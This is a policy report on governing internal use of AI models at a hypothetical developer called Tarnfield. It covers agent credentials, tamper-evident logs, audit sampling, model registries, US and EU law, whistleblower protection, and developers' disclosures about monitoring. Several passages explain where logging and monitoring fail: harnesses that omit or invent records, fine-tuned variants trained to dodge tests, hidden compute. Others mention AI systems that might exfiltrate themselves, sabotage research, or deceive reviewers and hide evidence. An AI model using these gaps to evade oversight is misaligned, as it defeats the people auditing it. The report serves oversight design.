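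AI agents start many of Tarnfield's sessions. For example, an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent starts three more agents, and one of them sends a request to Heron-4. Stix and colleagues suggest that usage policies could give AI systems their own identities and permissions. But an agent can't answer a challenge or be fired, so Tarnfield also requires a person to be responsible for every agent.

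The gateway gives each agent its own credentials, which expire when its task ends. It copies the responsible person's number into every record the agent produces and links the record to the session that started the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues include a similar link in their record format, along with the scope of the authority one agent passes to another. These links let a representative trace an odd request back through the chain of agents to the engineer.

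An agent can never do more than the person responsible for it is allowed to do. If the engineer isn't one of the 12 permitted users of Heron-4-H, his agents can't use it either, no matter how many agents the request passes through. Jobs that run every night have a named owner, and they stop if the owner leaves the company and nobody takes them over.

Agents shouldn't record their own approvals. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a document agent emails a file to a journalist. The agent's log contains a confirmation under a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching approval, so the email breaks the firm's policy. Tarnfield's gateway likewise accepts only permissions that a person has approved through the permission server. A person can approve similar actions in a batch, which avoids dozens of prompts that people would soon click through without reading.

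Separate credentials for agents and people matter too. In another of Zhao's examples, a mail server records four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. A person might have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth.

Whoever is responsible for an agent has to explain what it did, even if they didn't watch it. An engineer with 50 agents running overnight may know very little about any particular request. Tarnfield could limit how many agents one person may run, but it would probably lose some of the speed that made the agents worth having.

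### Making later changes visible

Someone who controls the log server might delete an embarrassing record or change its stated purpose. Tarnfield can't make that impossible, but it can make the tampering detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing even one letter changes the code, and finding two texts with the same code is practically impossible.

The simplest arrangement is a hash chain. If H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with record i, then

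h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i).

Each hash depends on the record and on the hash before it. If someone changes the purpose in record 612,408, its hash changes, and so does every later hash in the log. Anyone who kept a copy of a later hash can see that it no longer matches the log.

Somebody outside the log team must have that copy, because a log server can recalculate the whole chain after a record is changed. Crosby and Wallach measured 1,750 entries a second on a single processor core in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, and at that speed a month of Tarnfield's records would take about ten minutes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept by the organisation under scrutiny may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust that organisation. Tarnfield therefore sends the latest hash every evening to all 30 representatives and to the outside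 auditor. The hash is a single line of text and discloses nothing about the records.

A hash chain is slow to check because a reader must work through all the later records to confirm an old one. A Merkle tree is much faster. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, gives an example with four records. The log server hashes each record, combines the four hashes in pairs to make two more, and combines those two into a single top hash, which changes if any record changes.

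Suppose a representative wants to check that record 612,408 is in a log of a million records. She hashes the record herself, and the server gives her the neighbouring hash, which she combines with her own to calculate the hash above. She repeats this at each level up to the top, then compares her result with the top hash she received that evening. Since 2^20 is just over a million, she needs about 20 hashes from the server, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed a 3 KB proof, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain.

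She should also check that today's log still contains everything that was in yesterday's. Otherwise the company could keep two logs and show one to her and the other to the auditor. Crosby and Wallach's tree can produce a short proof that one version extends another, and readers who compare their top hashes can tell whether they have all seen the same log. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a test log of 10,000 events, a hash chain alone revealed edits in nine of the ten places they tried, missing only the last entry. It revealed none of the duplicate logs until they compared the logs with hashes published elsewhere.

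These methods already work on a large scale. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees and covers billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026). But the methods work only if people check the records. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor, and Tarnfield would meet that condition if any one of its 30 representatives were incorruptible.

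### What the hashes cannot show

An intact chain of hashes doesn't show that every use was recorded or that the stated purposes were true. If the chief scientist enters "P1, test plan 88" but asks Heron-4-H for something else, the log will contain a false purpose and the chain will still be intact.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the program that runs an AI agent and records what it does. They added a hash chain to the harness's record, then made the harness leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Records can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, an unmodified harness called SWE-agent failed to record replies that it had rejected.

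Zhao proves a more general result. If every logged use in May was proper, the log would look the same whether or not somebody also made an improper use and kept it out. An auditor who sees only the company's own log therefore has no reliable way to confirm that every use was proper. Signatures and hashes don't help because they protect only the uses that were logged.

An independent record does help. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the messages between harness and model, then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two records. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Similarly, the team that runs Tarnfield's models could keep its own count of requests and compare it with the gateway's every night. That would expose a gateway administrator who deleted his own sessions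 before they reached the log server, unless someone on the other team helped him hide them. The comparison would still miss someone who had copied the weights and ran the model elsewhere on the company's chips.

Comparing recorded use with metered compute might reveal that kind of hidden use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a possible system in which verified receipts for each workload add up to a data centre's full capacity. Suppose Tarnfield's meters show 30 million GPU-hours in May and its records explain 28.5 million. The missing 1.5 million could include a large training run, but the cause could also be innocent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared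 at 10^25 operations might take 1.5 × 10^25. An executive's private conversations, at perhaps 50 GPU-hours, would be too small to notice in a gap of that size. Electrical measurements can narrow the gap a little. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, Tarnfield's 30 million GPU-hours would produce over three million false alarms a month, and the method would still not identify who had sent a request.

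### Reading a sample

Reading a million records a month, at a minute each, would take about 100 people working full time, so Tarnfield's representatives read a random sample.

Suppose 50 of May's sessions were improper and each session independently has a 1% chance of being sampled. The chance that none of the 50 is sampled is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance that at least one is sampled is about 39%. With a 5% sample, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Reading the 1% sample takes about 170 hours a month, roughly one full-time job, while reading the 5% sample takes more than 830 hours, or about five jobs.

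Readers may not recognise an improper session even when the sample includes it. If they recognise only one improper record in five, the 5% sample gives them a 39% chance of catching at least one, and the 1% sample gives them less than 10%. The one in five is a guess, and the real rate could be much lower for a user who chose a plausible purpose.

Dai and colleagues offer indirect evidence on this. They asked 20 people to read records of agents' work and say whether anyone had altered them. Groups of three, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. The readers were looking for tampering rather than misuse, and they didn't know who was working on what, as a colleague would. But if Tarnfield's representatives also suspected a tenth of the records of proper use, a 1% sample would give them about 1,000 false suspicions a month. If there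 were 50 improper sessions a month, the sample would include one only about every other month on average.

Random reading on its own is therefore a poor use of the representatives' time. Tarnfield has them read every session in which a senior manager used an unreleased model and every session with Heron-4-H. There are 600 Heron-4-H sessions a month, which take about ten hours to read. If all 50 improper sessions were in those two groups, the representatives would read them all. Tarnfield keeps the random sample as a check on all other sessions. It draws the sample only after the evening's hash has gone out because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, someone who knows that nobody will audit an entry can tamper with it safely.

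### Updates and fine-tuned variants

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or update their entries in a government registry twice a year. Charnock and colleagues propose reporting every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of internal models changes significantly. Updates on fixed dates alone would reach staff too slowly. Mythos Preview was in wide use among Anthropic's staff for six weeks before its announcement. A registry updated every 90 days would have had a 47% chance of being updated in that period, and one updated twice a year would have had a 23% chance.

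Tarnfield keeps its registry current by having the gateway refuse any model whose fingerprint isn't listed. A team has to register a new model before using it, so nobody has to remember a deadline. Changes to the permitted users, purposes or tools also have to be registered before they take effect, and the registry keeps the old versions so that readers can see what the rules were on a given day.

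Fine-tuning makes this harder, because every run changes the weights and produces a new fingerprint. Tarnfield's researchers make about 300 variants a week and abandon most of them within days. Full entries for all of them would make the 40 models that matter hard to find. McKernon and colleagues would group models into families and let developers update the information only for the most capable members. That could leave out Heron-4-H, which can do much the same things as its parent and differs mainly in what it refuses.

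At Tarnfield, each variant automatically gets one line under its parent, with its creator, purpose and an expiry date two weeks away. A variant needs a full entry and new approval if anyone outside the creator's team wants to use it, if the team wants to keep it past that date, or if it answers test requests that its parent refuses. Forethought mentions automatic testing after fine-tuning as a possibility, but warns that people might game the tests. For example, a researcher could train a variant to refuse the test questions and answer everything else.

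### What it would cost

Charnock and colleagues expect the initial setup, including the inventory, to take the most resources. After that, they expect each report to take fairly few resources for a developer that already produces safety documents, though they didn't estimate the money or staff time needed.

Tarnfield's first inventory takes 120 working days, or three for each model. Its engineers compare the models the gateway serves, the weights in storage and the jobs running on the company's chips, and the three lists don't match. Someone has to find out who owns a forgotten model, whether anyone still uses it and who approved it, if anyone did.

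The records would take up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system uses 512 bytes for each event and adds a delay of about 48 microseconds, though they measured this mostly on simulated work. At that size, a million session records a month would take up about half a gigabyte. Even at 200 actions per session, recording every action by every agent would take only about 100 gigabytes a month.

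Staff time costs much more. If staff spent five seconds entering a purpose for each of a million sessions a month, it would take almost 1,400 hours, the equivalent of eight or nine full-time employees. Tarnfield therefore carries the purpose over from the project and asks for a new one only for sensitive models. The representatives also need time to read and to follow up on challenges, and the people they challenge need time to reply.

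Forethought also warns that a court could order a company to hand over its logs as evidence. Tarnfield deletes usage records after two years unless they belong to an open case. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a log server delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else, so representatives can check that the company didn't also delete an inconvenient record from last month.

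## What laws require developers to record and whom they must tell

Tarnfield keeps its registry by choice. California, New York and the European Union have made rules that address the internal use of frontier models, but none would require Tarnfield to list its internal models, record who uses them or show employees the records. The rules mostly require a developer to explain to a government office how it manages catastrophic risk. Employees who want information have to rely on labour law, and few people at American AI developers would qualify.

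### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before.

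A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and explain how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

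Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 doesn't specify what developers should disclose about internal deployments. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee likewise noted, in its analysis of the bill, that it set no particular standards for developers' disclosures. A developer could therefore write an accurate summary without naming any model or counting its users. The only retention period the act sets for developers applies to redactions, not usage records. A company that redacts part of a published document must keep the redacted information for five years.

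Developers submit the summaries confidentially through a state portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to. Only Cal OES staff with "a specific need to know" may read reports on internal use, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. A Tarnfield employee therefore couldn't find out from the state what her employer had reported. She could read its published framework and, once outsiders had access to a new model, the public report on that model.

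The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some misuse that a registry might expose. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a chief executive personally directed a private model to gain political influence, that would probably fall outside the definition.

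SB 53 can make a voluntary registry binding, because it requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Tarnfield wrote its registry into its framework as an internal governance practice, the chief executive could no longer close it quietly with an email. He would have to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The publicity could worry him even if the fine did not, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it.

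The law penalizes a company for breaking commitments in its framework, but not for leaving commitments out. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for these frameworks. A cautious lawyer might well advise Tarnfield to keep the registry but leave it out of its framework.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Kwon and Casper found the two states' provisions on internal use nearly identical, including those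 on confidential quarterly summaries.

New York will also require large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew the registration every two years. That register will identify companies but won't list the models they use internally. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad, so the department might one day ask for an inventory of models, though that inventory would be for the department, not for staff. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a model that Tarnfield built and used only in California might fall outside it.

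Illinois passed a third state law in July 2026. From January 2028, large developers there must have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries. If Tarnfield had promised a registry in its framework, an auditor would have reason to check that the registry existed and matched the models in use.

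### The EU's code of practice

European rules come closest to requiring a usage record. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" they pose. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still show that they meet the Act's requirements.

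Delaney and colleagues cite two of the code's provisions. Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to tell the European AI Office how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including its use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Measure 7.3 requires a description of all the security measures in place, presumably including access controls.

Tarnfield might satisfy the part of Measure 7.1 on internal use by writing that Heron-4 produces half of the company's training code and reviews the other half. The measure covers how the model is used, not who used it. Good usage records would make the description more accurate, but the company could also write one by asking its team leaders. Neither measure entitles employees to read the report.

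It is also uncertain whether a purely internal model needs such a report. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed reports are due when a developer places a model on the market. For a model that never leaves the company, the AI Office would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. But the AI Act also covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of the Act's recitals treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. On that reading, most internal models with tools and access to company code would be covered. Kwon and Casper think this reading is plausible but say key boundaries are untested.

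### Would a registry close the gaps?

Kwon and Casper studied the two state laws, the EU rules and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that the scope is unclear, that assessments are tied to fixed points in time, and that regulators know far less than the companies they oversee. A registry that staff could read would help with all three problems, but more with some than with others.

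The scope is unclear partly because neither California nor New York defines "extensively". Tarnfield's 12 permitted users run about 600 sessions a month on the helpful-only Heron-4-H, which a lawyer could argue is either extensive use or very little. A registry avoids the question for staff by listing every unreleased model regardless of how much people use it, but it doesn't determine which duties the company owes the state.

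Kwon and Casper suggest that lawmakers could instead set a threshold for the total compute used to run a model. Companies would find that harder to game, and Tarnfield's usage records already contain that total. But Kwon and Casper concede that the threshold might not match risk. At Tarnfield, it could cover a harmless writing assistant that 3,000 people use all day, while leaving out Heron-4-H.

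An internal model can change a great deal between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may have very different abilities, even though the company judged no single change important enough to report. A registry would help most directly here. Because Tarnfield's gateway refuses models with unlisted fingerprints, every retrained version gets a dated entry, and a colleague could see that the model had changed 20 times since its last assessment. Somebody would still have to test the model to find out whether it had become more dangerous.

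Kwon and Casper mention continuous logging of changes, evaluations and incidents as one remedy, but warn that regulators or auditors would need enough expertise to interpret the logs. Many of Tarnfield's staff already have that expertise.

How much a staff registry would help regulators is less clear. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Kwon and Casper, however, find no independent verification mechanism in the law. Its wording supports them, since it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to inspect a model or demand the data behind a summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also argues that transparency alone isn't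 enough. The proposed federal law would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

A staff registry would give officials a specific document to request and employees a record to compare with the company's public framework, though regulators wouldn't receive it automatically. Employees couldn't compare it with the confidential summaries, where misleading claims may be most likely to go unnoticed. Tarnfield could solve this by showing its staff representatives each summary it sends. SB 53 requires the state to limit access to the summaries, but it doesn't forbid a developer from sharing its own with employees.

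California may require more of developers. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including ongoing oversight requirements (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### What employees can demand to know

When the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 26(7) will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them at work. The high-risk category includes software that screens job applicants, helps decide promotions and dismissals, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitors their performance. A model that writes code or tests biological knowledge isn't high-risk merely because employees use it. If Tarnfield used an AI system to score people's productivity from the usage records, Article 26(7) would require it to tell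 its European staff about that system, but not about the 40 models in the records.

Germany's Works Constitution Act lets staff elect a works council at any workplace with at least five permanent employees who can vote. Section 80 requires the employer to give the council, fully and in good time, the information it needs for its tasks, and to supply documents on request. Section 90 requires the employer to inform the council about planned working methods early enough for its suggestions to influence the plan. Since 2021, that section has expressly included the use of artificial intelligence. When a council has to assess AI, Section 80 treats an outside expert as necessary, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one.

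If Tarnfield opened an office in Munich with 120 employees, they could elect a seven-member works council. The council could probably require Tarnfield to tell it that engineers there would work with Heron-4 and how this would change their jobs. It could also ask what the usage records would contain about the engineers. German law separately gives councils a say over technology that monitors staff.

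The council would have a much weaker claim to know what the chief scientist was doing with Heron-4-H in California. Section 80 ties information to the council's own tasks, such as checking that the employer obeys rules that protect its employees, and a secret business strategy may have no obvious connection with those tasks. Still, works councils show that an employer can share sensitive plans with a small elected group. Council members must by law keep trade secrets confidential if the employer has designated them as secret. Tarnfield would need roughly the same commitment from its 30 representatives.

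The United States has no general equivalent. Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer must bargain in good faith with its employees' union, which includes supplying information the union needs to bargain or enforce a contract. Labour law presumes that information about the represented workers' pay, hours and conditions is relevant, but the union has to show why anything else is. A union at Tarnfield could make a good case for seeing usage records that managers had used to discipline its members, or information about a model that was going to replace them. It would struggle to show that an executive's private use of a model affected anyone's working conditions.

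A union might not get relevant records in the form it wants. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), a union was pursuing a complaint for workers whom the company had passed over because of their aptitude test scores. It asked for the tests, the answer sheets and the scores with names attached. The company offered to send the tests to a psychologist chosen by the union and to release any worker's score if that worker consented. The Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board had gone too far in ordering the company to give the tests directly to the union, and that the company could ask for consent before releasing the scores.

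Tarnfield's lawyers could use the decision to defend similar arrangements, such as offering usage records with codes in place of names or letting an outside specialist examine a restricted model and report to the union. But the Labor Board still expects a company with a real interest in secrecy to negotiate some way of meeting the union's need, so an employer can't refuse every request just by calling the information confidential.

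This right has no practical use for most people at American AI developers, because it belongs to a union that employees have chosen and not to individuals. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States are union members, and the leading developers don't appear to bargain with unions for their research staff. The law also excludes supervisors, independent contractors and managers who help set company policy, and some senior researchers might count as managers. Employees without a union still have legal protection when they act together over working conditions, so Tarnfield's engineers could jointly ask for a registry, but the company could legally refuse.

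### Whistleblowers and reasonable cause

An employee who has no right to see a record may still be protected if she reports what she knows. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules.

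The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Late amendments to California's AI law narrowed the group of people who qualify for whistleblower protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also calls the definition narrow and predicts that the law's qualifications and unclear remedies will make lawsuits long and expensive.

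Employees outside the definition can fall back on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors, whom AI companies often use for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It also doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. LawAI describes New York's general whistleblower law as broader on both points. This breadth matters because the RAISE Act has no comparable protections of its own, as Kwon and Casper note.

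The EU's whistleblower directive extends to contractors, job applicants and former staff, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and they may go to an authority without first telling their employer.

These rules would treat four people at Tarnfield very differently:

| Person | Legal right to information about internal models | Protection for reporting |
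|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity tester, California | None beyond public documents | SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
| Sales engineer, California | None beyond public documents | Section 1102.5, for suspected violations of law |
| Contract red-teamer, California | None beyond public documents | Neither of these laws |
| Engineer, Munich | Through the works council, where relevant to its tasks | EU directive, for suspected breaches of the AI Act |

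A registry would help the biosecurity tester most when she has to show reasonable cause. Suppose she hears that somebody has been using Heron-4-H to design a pathogen. The rumour alone is poor evidence, but with access to the registry she could point out that the model's only permitted purposes are testing for dangerous abilities and testing filters. A staff representative could then find 40 sessions recorded under a test plan that finished in April. The tester still wouldn't know what the user had asked the model, but she only has to show that her belief was reasonable, not that a crime took place, and dated records would make that much easier.

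The sales engineer would benefit in a different way if the registry were part of Tarnfield's published framework. She might not be able to identify a catastrophic risk, but she could notice that her team was using a model the registry didn't list. Since SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, the omission could itself violate the law, and section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported it. This is an inference from the two statutes, and a court might disagree.

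Recording the date of each challenge could also help prove retaliation. If the tester questioned a session on 3 June, the model's owner replied on 8 June, and her manager demoted her on 20 June, the log would show that the company knew about her concern before the demotion.

But SB 53 might not protect her for raising the concern with a staff representative, because most representatives are neither her superiors nor covered employees with authority to investigate. Tarnfield could probably fix this by giving its representatives formal responsibility for identifying critical safety risks and authority to investigate them. They would then seem to meet the definition of covered employees, which would protect their own reports as well as hers.

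An employee who copies a registry entry as evidence may also be accused of stealing trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees and contractors immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The EU directive shields people who report violations from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An employee whose company invited her to read the registry is much safer than one who searched a restricted folder.

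The records could also weaken an honest complaint. If the person misusing Heron-4-H had entered a plausible purpose each time, Tarnfield could cite hundreds of records to argue that the tester had no reason for suspicion. She would then have to explain why she distrusted the records, perhaps because she worked on the tests and knew that nobody had needed so many sessions.

### When a court asks for the logs

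Forethought warns that a court could order a company to hand over its logs, which is a serious risk for American developers. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other if the burden is proportionate and no legal privilege applies. In 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered the company to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Those were customers' conversations, but a court could also order a developer to produce relevant records of internal use.

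Tarnfield's lawyers might worry most about what colleagues write to each other. A question such as "Why did the chief scientist need 300 GPU-hours for this?" could sound damning to a jury even if he had a good answer. If staff knew that a hostile lawyer might read their challenges, some would word them too cautiously to be clear, and others would raise them in person instead of in writing.

Sending the registry through the legal department wouldn't make it privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts about who used a model. A company would also struggle to claim that records open to 3,000 employees were confidential.

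Retention limits are a better answer. A company may generally delete records on a routine schedule if it has no legal duty to keep them. Tarnfield could therefore keep its two-year limit on usage records but delete the text of sessions, which would contain much of the most damaging material, after 30 days. It could keep registry entries permanently.

Once Tarnfield reasonably expected a lawsuit, it would have to stop deleting relevant records on schedule. American courts can impose severe penalties on a company that destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side. For a large AI developer that is nearly always in court, this duty to keep records could last for years and cover many of them. Tarnfield could still ask the judge for a protective order restricting who may read the records, and offer to replace names with codes.

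Short retention also makes the records a weaker deterrent. Davidson argued that someone planting a secret loyalty might fear discovery five years later, but a usage record that Tarnfield deletes after two years would be no help by then. Tarnfield could keep the riskiest records for longer, since five years of Heron-4-H sessions would come to only about 36,000 records.

Tarnfield could still be sued if it kept no records, because former employees can testify and emails survive. Without records, it might even be unable to defend itself. If a plaintiff claimed that Tarnfield's staff had used Heron-4 to attack a rival's network, complete usage records might show that nobody had used the model on the night of the alleged attack.

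## What developers disclose and what the incidents of 2026 showed

Tarnfield can answer an accusation only if its records are complete, and outsiders know little about how complete real developers' records are. Most of the public evidence comes from a survey of AI companies, the companies' own safety policies and METR's investigations. These sources cover whether companies keep records of what their internal models do and whether anyone checks those records. None describes a developer that lets ordinary staff read them.

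### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, sent eight developers a 34-question survey on 13 October 2025 for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety. It gave them until the end of the month to reply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai (a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI) replied, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

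Questions 23 to 25 were about internal deployment. The Future of Life Institute offered these answers:

- **Question 23** asked whether external safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. A company could answer "before", "after" or "other", or say that only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence had all come first.
- **Question 24** asked what safety testing the company requires before broad internal deployment. The choices ran from no formal requirements, through formal rules that were looser than those for release or equally strict, to the same risk management effort for both. A company could also describe its own arrangement.
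- **Question 25** asked which safeguards the company requires, and companies could tick several. They were filters against misuse; time-limited access to helpful-only models for staff who apply with a legitimate research need; logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days; a written plan to start logging once models reach a certain capability; analysis of all interactions for abnormal activity; and live monitoring that automatically edits or replaces suspicious outputs. "None" and "other" were also options.

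Logging all inputs and outputs would produce a content log, the most intrusive kind of record. The option on helpful-only models is a rule for an access list. Question 25 had no option for a registry or a usage record, and none of the three questions covered who could read what a company stored.

The institute defined broad deployment as many teams having access for normal use, and distinguished it from "development access" for teams that are testing a model or developing it further. A model that only the chief executive and two deputies used for business strategy would fit neither description. A company could therefore truthfully report having every safeguard and still keep no log for such a model.

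The table gives the most likely reading of the answers. The blanks and the split between xAI and Z.ai are probable, not certain.

| Developer | External tests (Q23) | Requirements for internal use (Q24) | Safeguards (Q25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After broad internal use | Extra controls for models at or approaching "Critical" capability | Referred to its answer to Q24 |
| xAI | Before | No formal requirements | Misuse filters; time-limited access to helpful-only models |
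| Z.ai | Specified tests before | Same effort as for external deployment | Time-limited access to helpful-only models; 30-day logging |
| Anthropic | No answer | No answer | A "nuanced rigorous approach" that depends on the product, harm and use |
| Google DeepMind | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Only one company ticked the option for 30-day logging, but others may have been logging too. In early 2026, Anthropic had at least a week of prompts from its internal coding agents, which it replayed to test Mythos Preview. OpenAI's answer to question 24 was about models at the highest capability level in its safety framework, and OpenAI said it had none at the time. The answer didn't mention logging, so it didn't show whether OpenAI kept records of the models its staff were already using.

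The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Z.ai's changing answers show why this matters. The institute says that in its summer 2025 survey the company ticked five safeguards, including logging, live monitoring and time-limited access to helpful-only models, but in the autumn it ticked only two. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists four, and the limit on helpful-only models is no longer among them.

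Z.ai may have changed its practices twice in a year. It's at least as likely that different people filled in the form, or that they read "require" differently. An employee who could open an access list with expiry dates would know which explanation was right, at least for the helpful-only models.

Companies that don't reply are even harder to assess. Five of nine companies answered the institute's survey in 2026. Meta had started answering, but xAI, which told the institute in summer 2025 that it had no formal requirements for internal deployment, had stopped. Taking part in the survey is one of the institute's 37 indicators, so not answering counts against a company, but a company with poor internal controls may prefer that to describing them.

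### From silence to partial monitoring

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the companies' public materials in 2025 and worried that their internal AI use was largely unmonitored. In *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he advised readers to assume that a company couldn't see every internal use of its models unless it specifically said otherwise. He regarded logging and later analysis as the minimum, and thought companies would probably soon also need real-time controls that could intervene in the most urgent interactions.

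Adler inferred a lack of monitoring from a lack of public statements, but a company might have been monitoring without announcing it. By November 2025, the institute had done its own search and similarly found no public plan at Anthropic or OpenAI for controlling misaligned models used internally, beyond conditional promises in their safety frameworks.

By June 2026 both companies had disclosed more, and OpenAI had given the most detail about a system already in use. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents. It has access to the full history of each session, including the agent's reasoning, the user's messages and the tools the agent called. It alerts the company to actions that may conflict with what the user wanted or break OpenAI's security or compliance policies. The system covers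 "all standard internal coding agent deployments".

This is a long way from the situation Adler described, but it mainly addresses a different problem from the one a staff registry is meant to solve. If an executive told a coding agent to collect compromising material on a board member and the agent did it, the agent would have done what its user wanted. The monitor would have reason to flag the request only if it broke a company policy, and the alert might then go to someone who works for that executive.

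OpenAI's 2026 survey answer has the same emphasis. The company told the institute that internal deployment becomes a concern as models reach its "High" level of cyber capability, because such a model might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, and "not because of misuse". OpenAI's safety framework also mentions logging every agent action in an "uneditable database" for later review. Such a database would resemble Tarnfield's log, but the framework lists it as an example of a possible safeguard, so OpenAI hasn't committed to building one.

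In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles severe risks, Anthropic promises to work towards "eyes on everything" in its AI development once its models can automate research in key areas. It would collect the logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from its published principles, and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

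The policy also discusses stricter controls, including separating teams from each other's work, preventing unauthorised changes to models, and enforcing an internal usage policy against employees "up to and including the CEO". These would come much closer to restraining a chief executive who had a private model. But Anthropic presents them only as recommendations for the whole industry, and hasn't promised to adopt them on its own.

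Anthropic also admits that its plan has a weakness, because the AI systems it expects to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments may be good at deceiving people and hiding evidence. If one AI system writes the records and another analyses them, there is more reason to let some humans read a sample.

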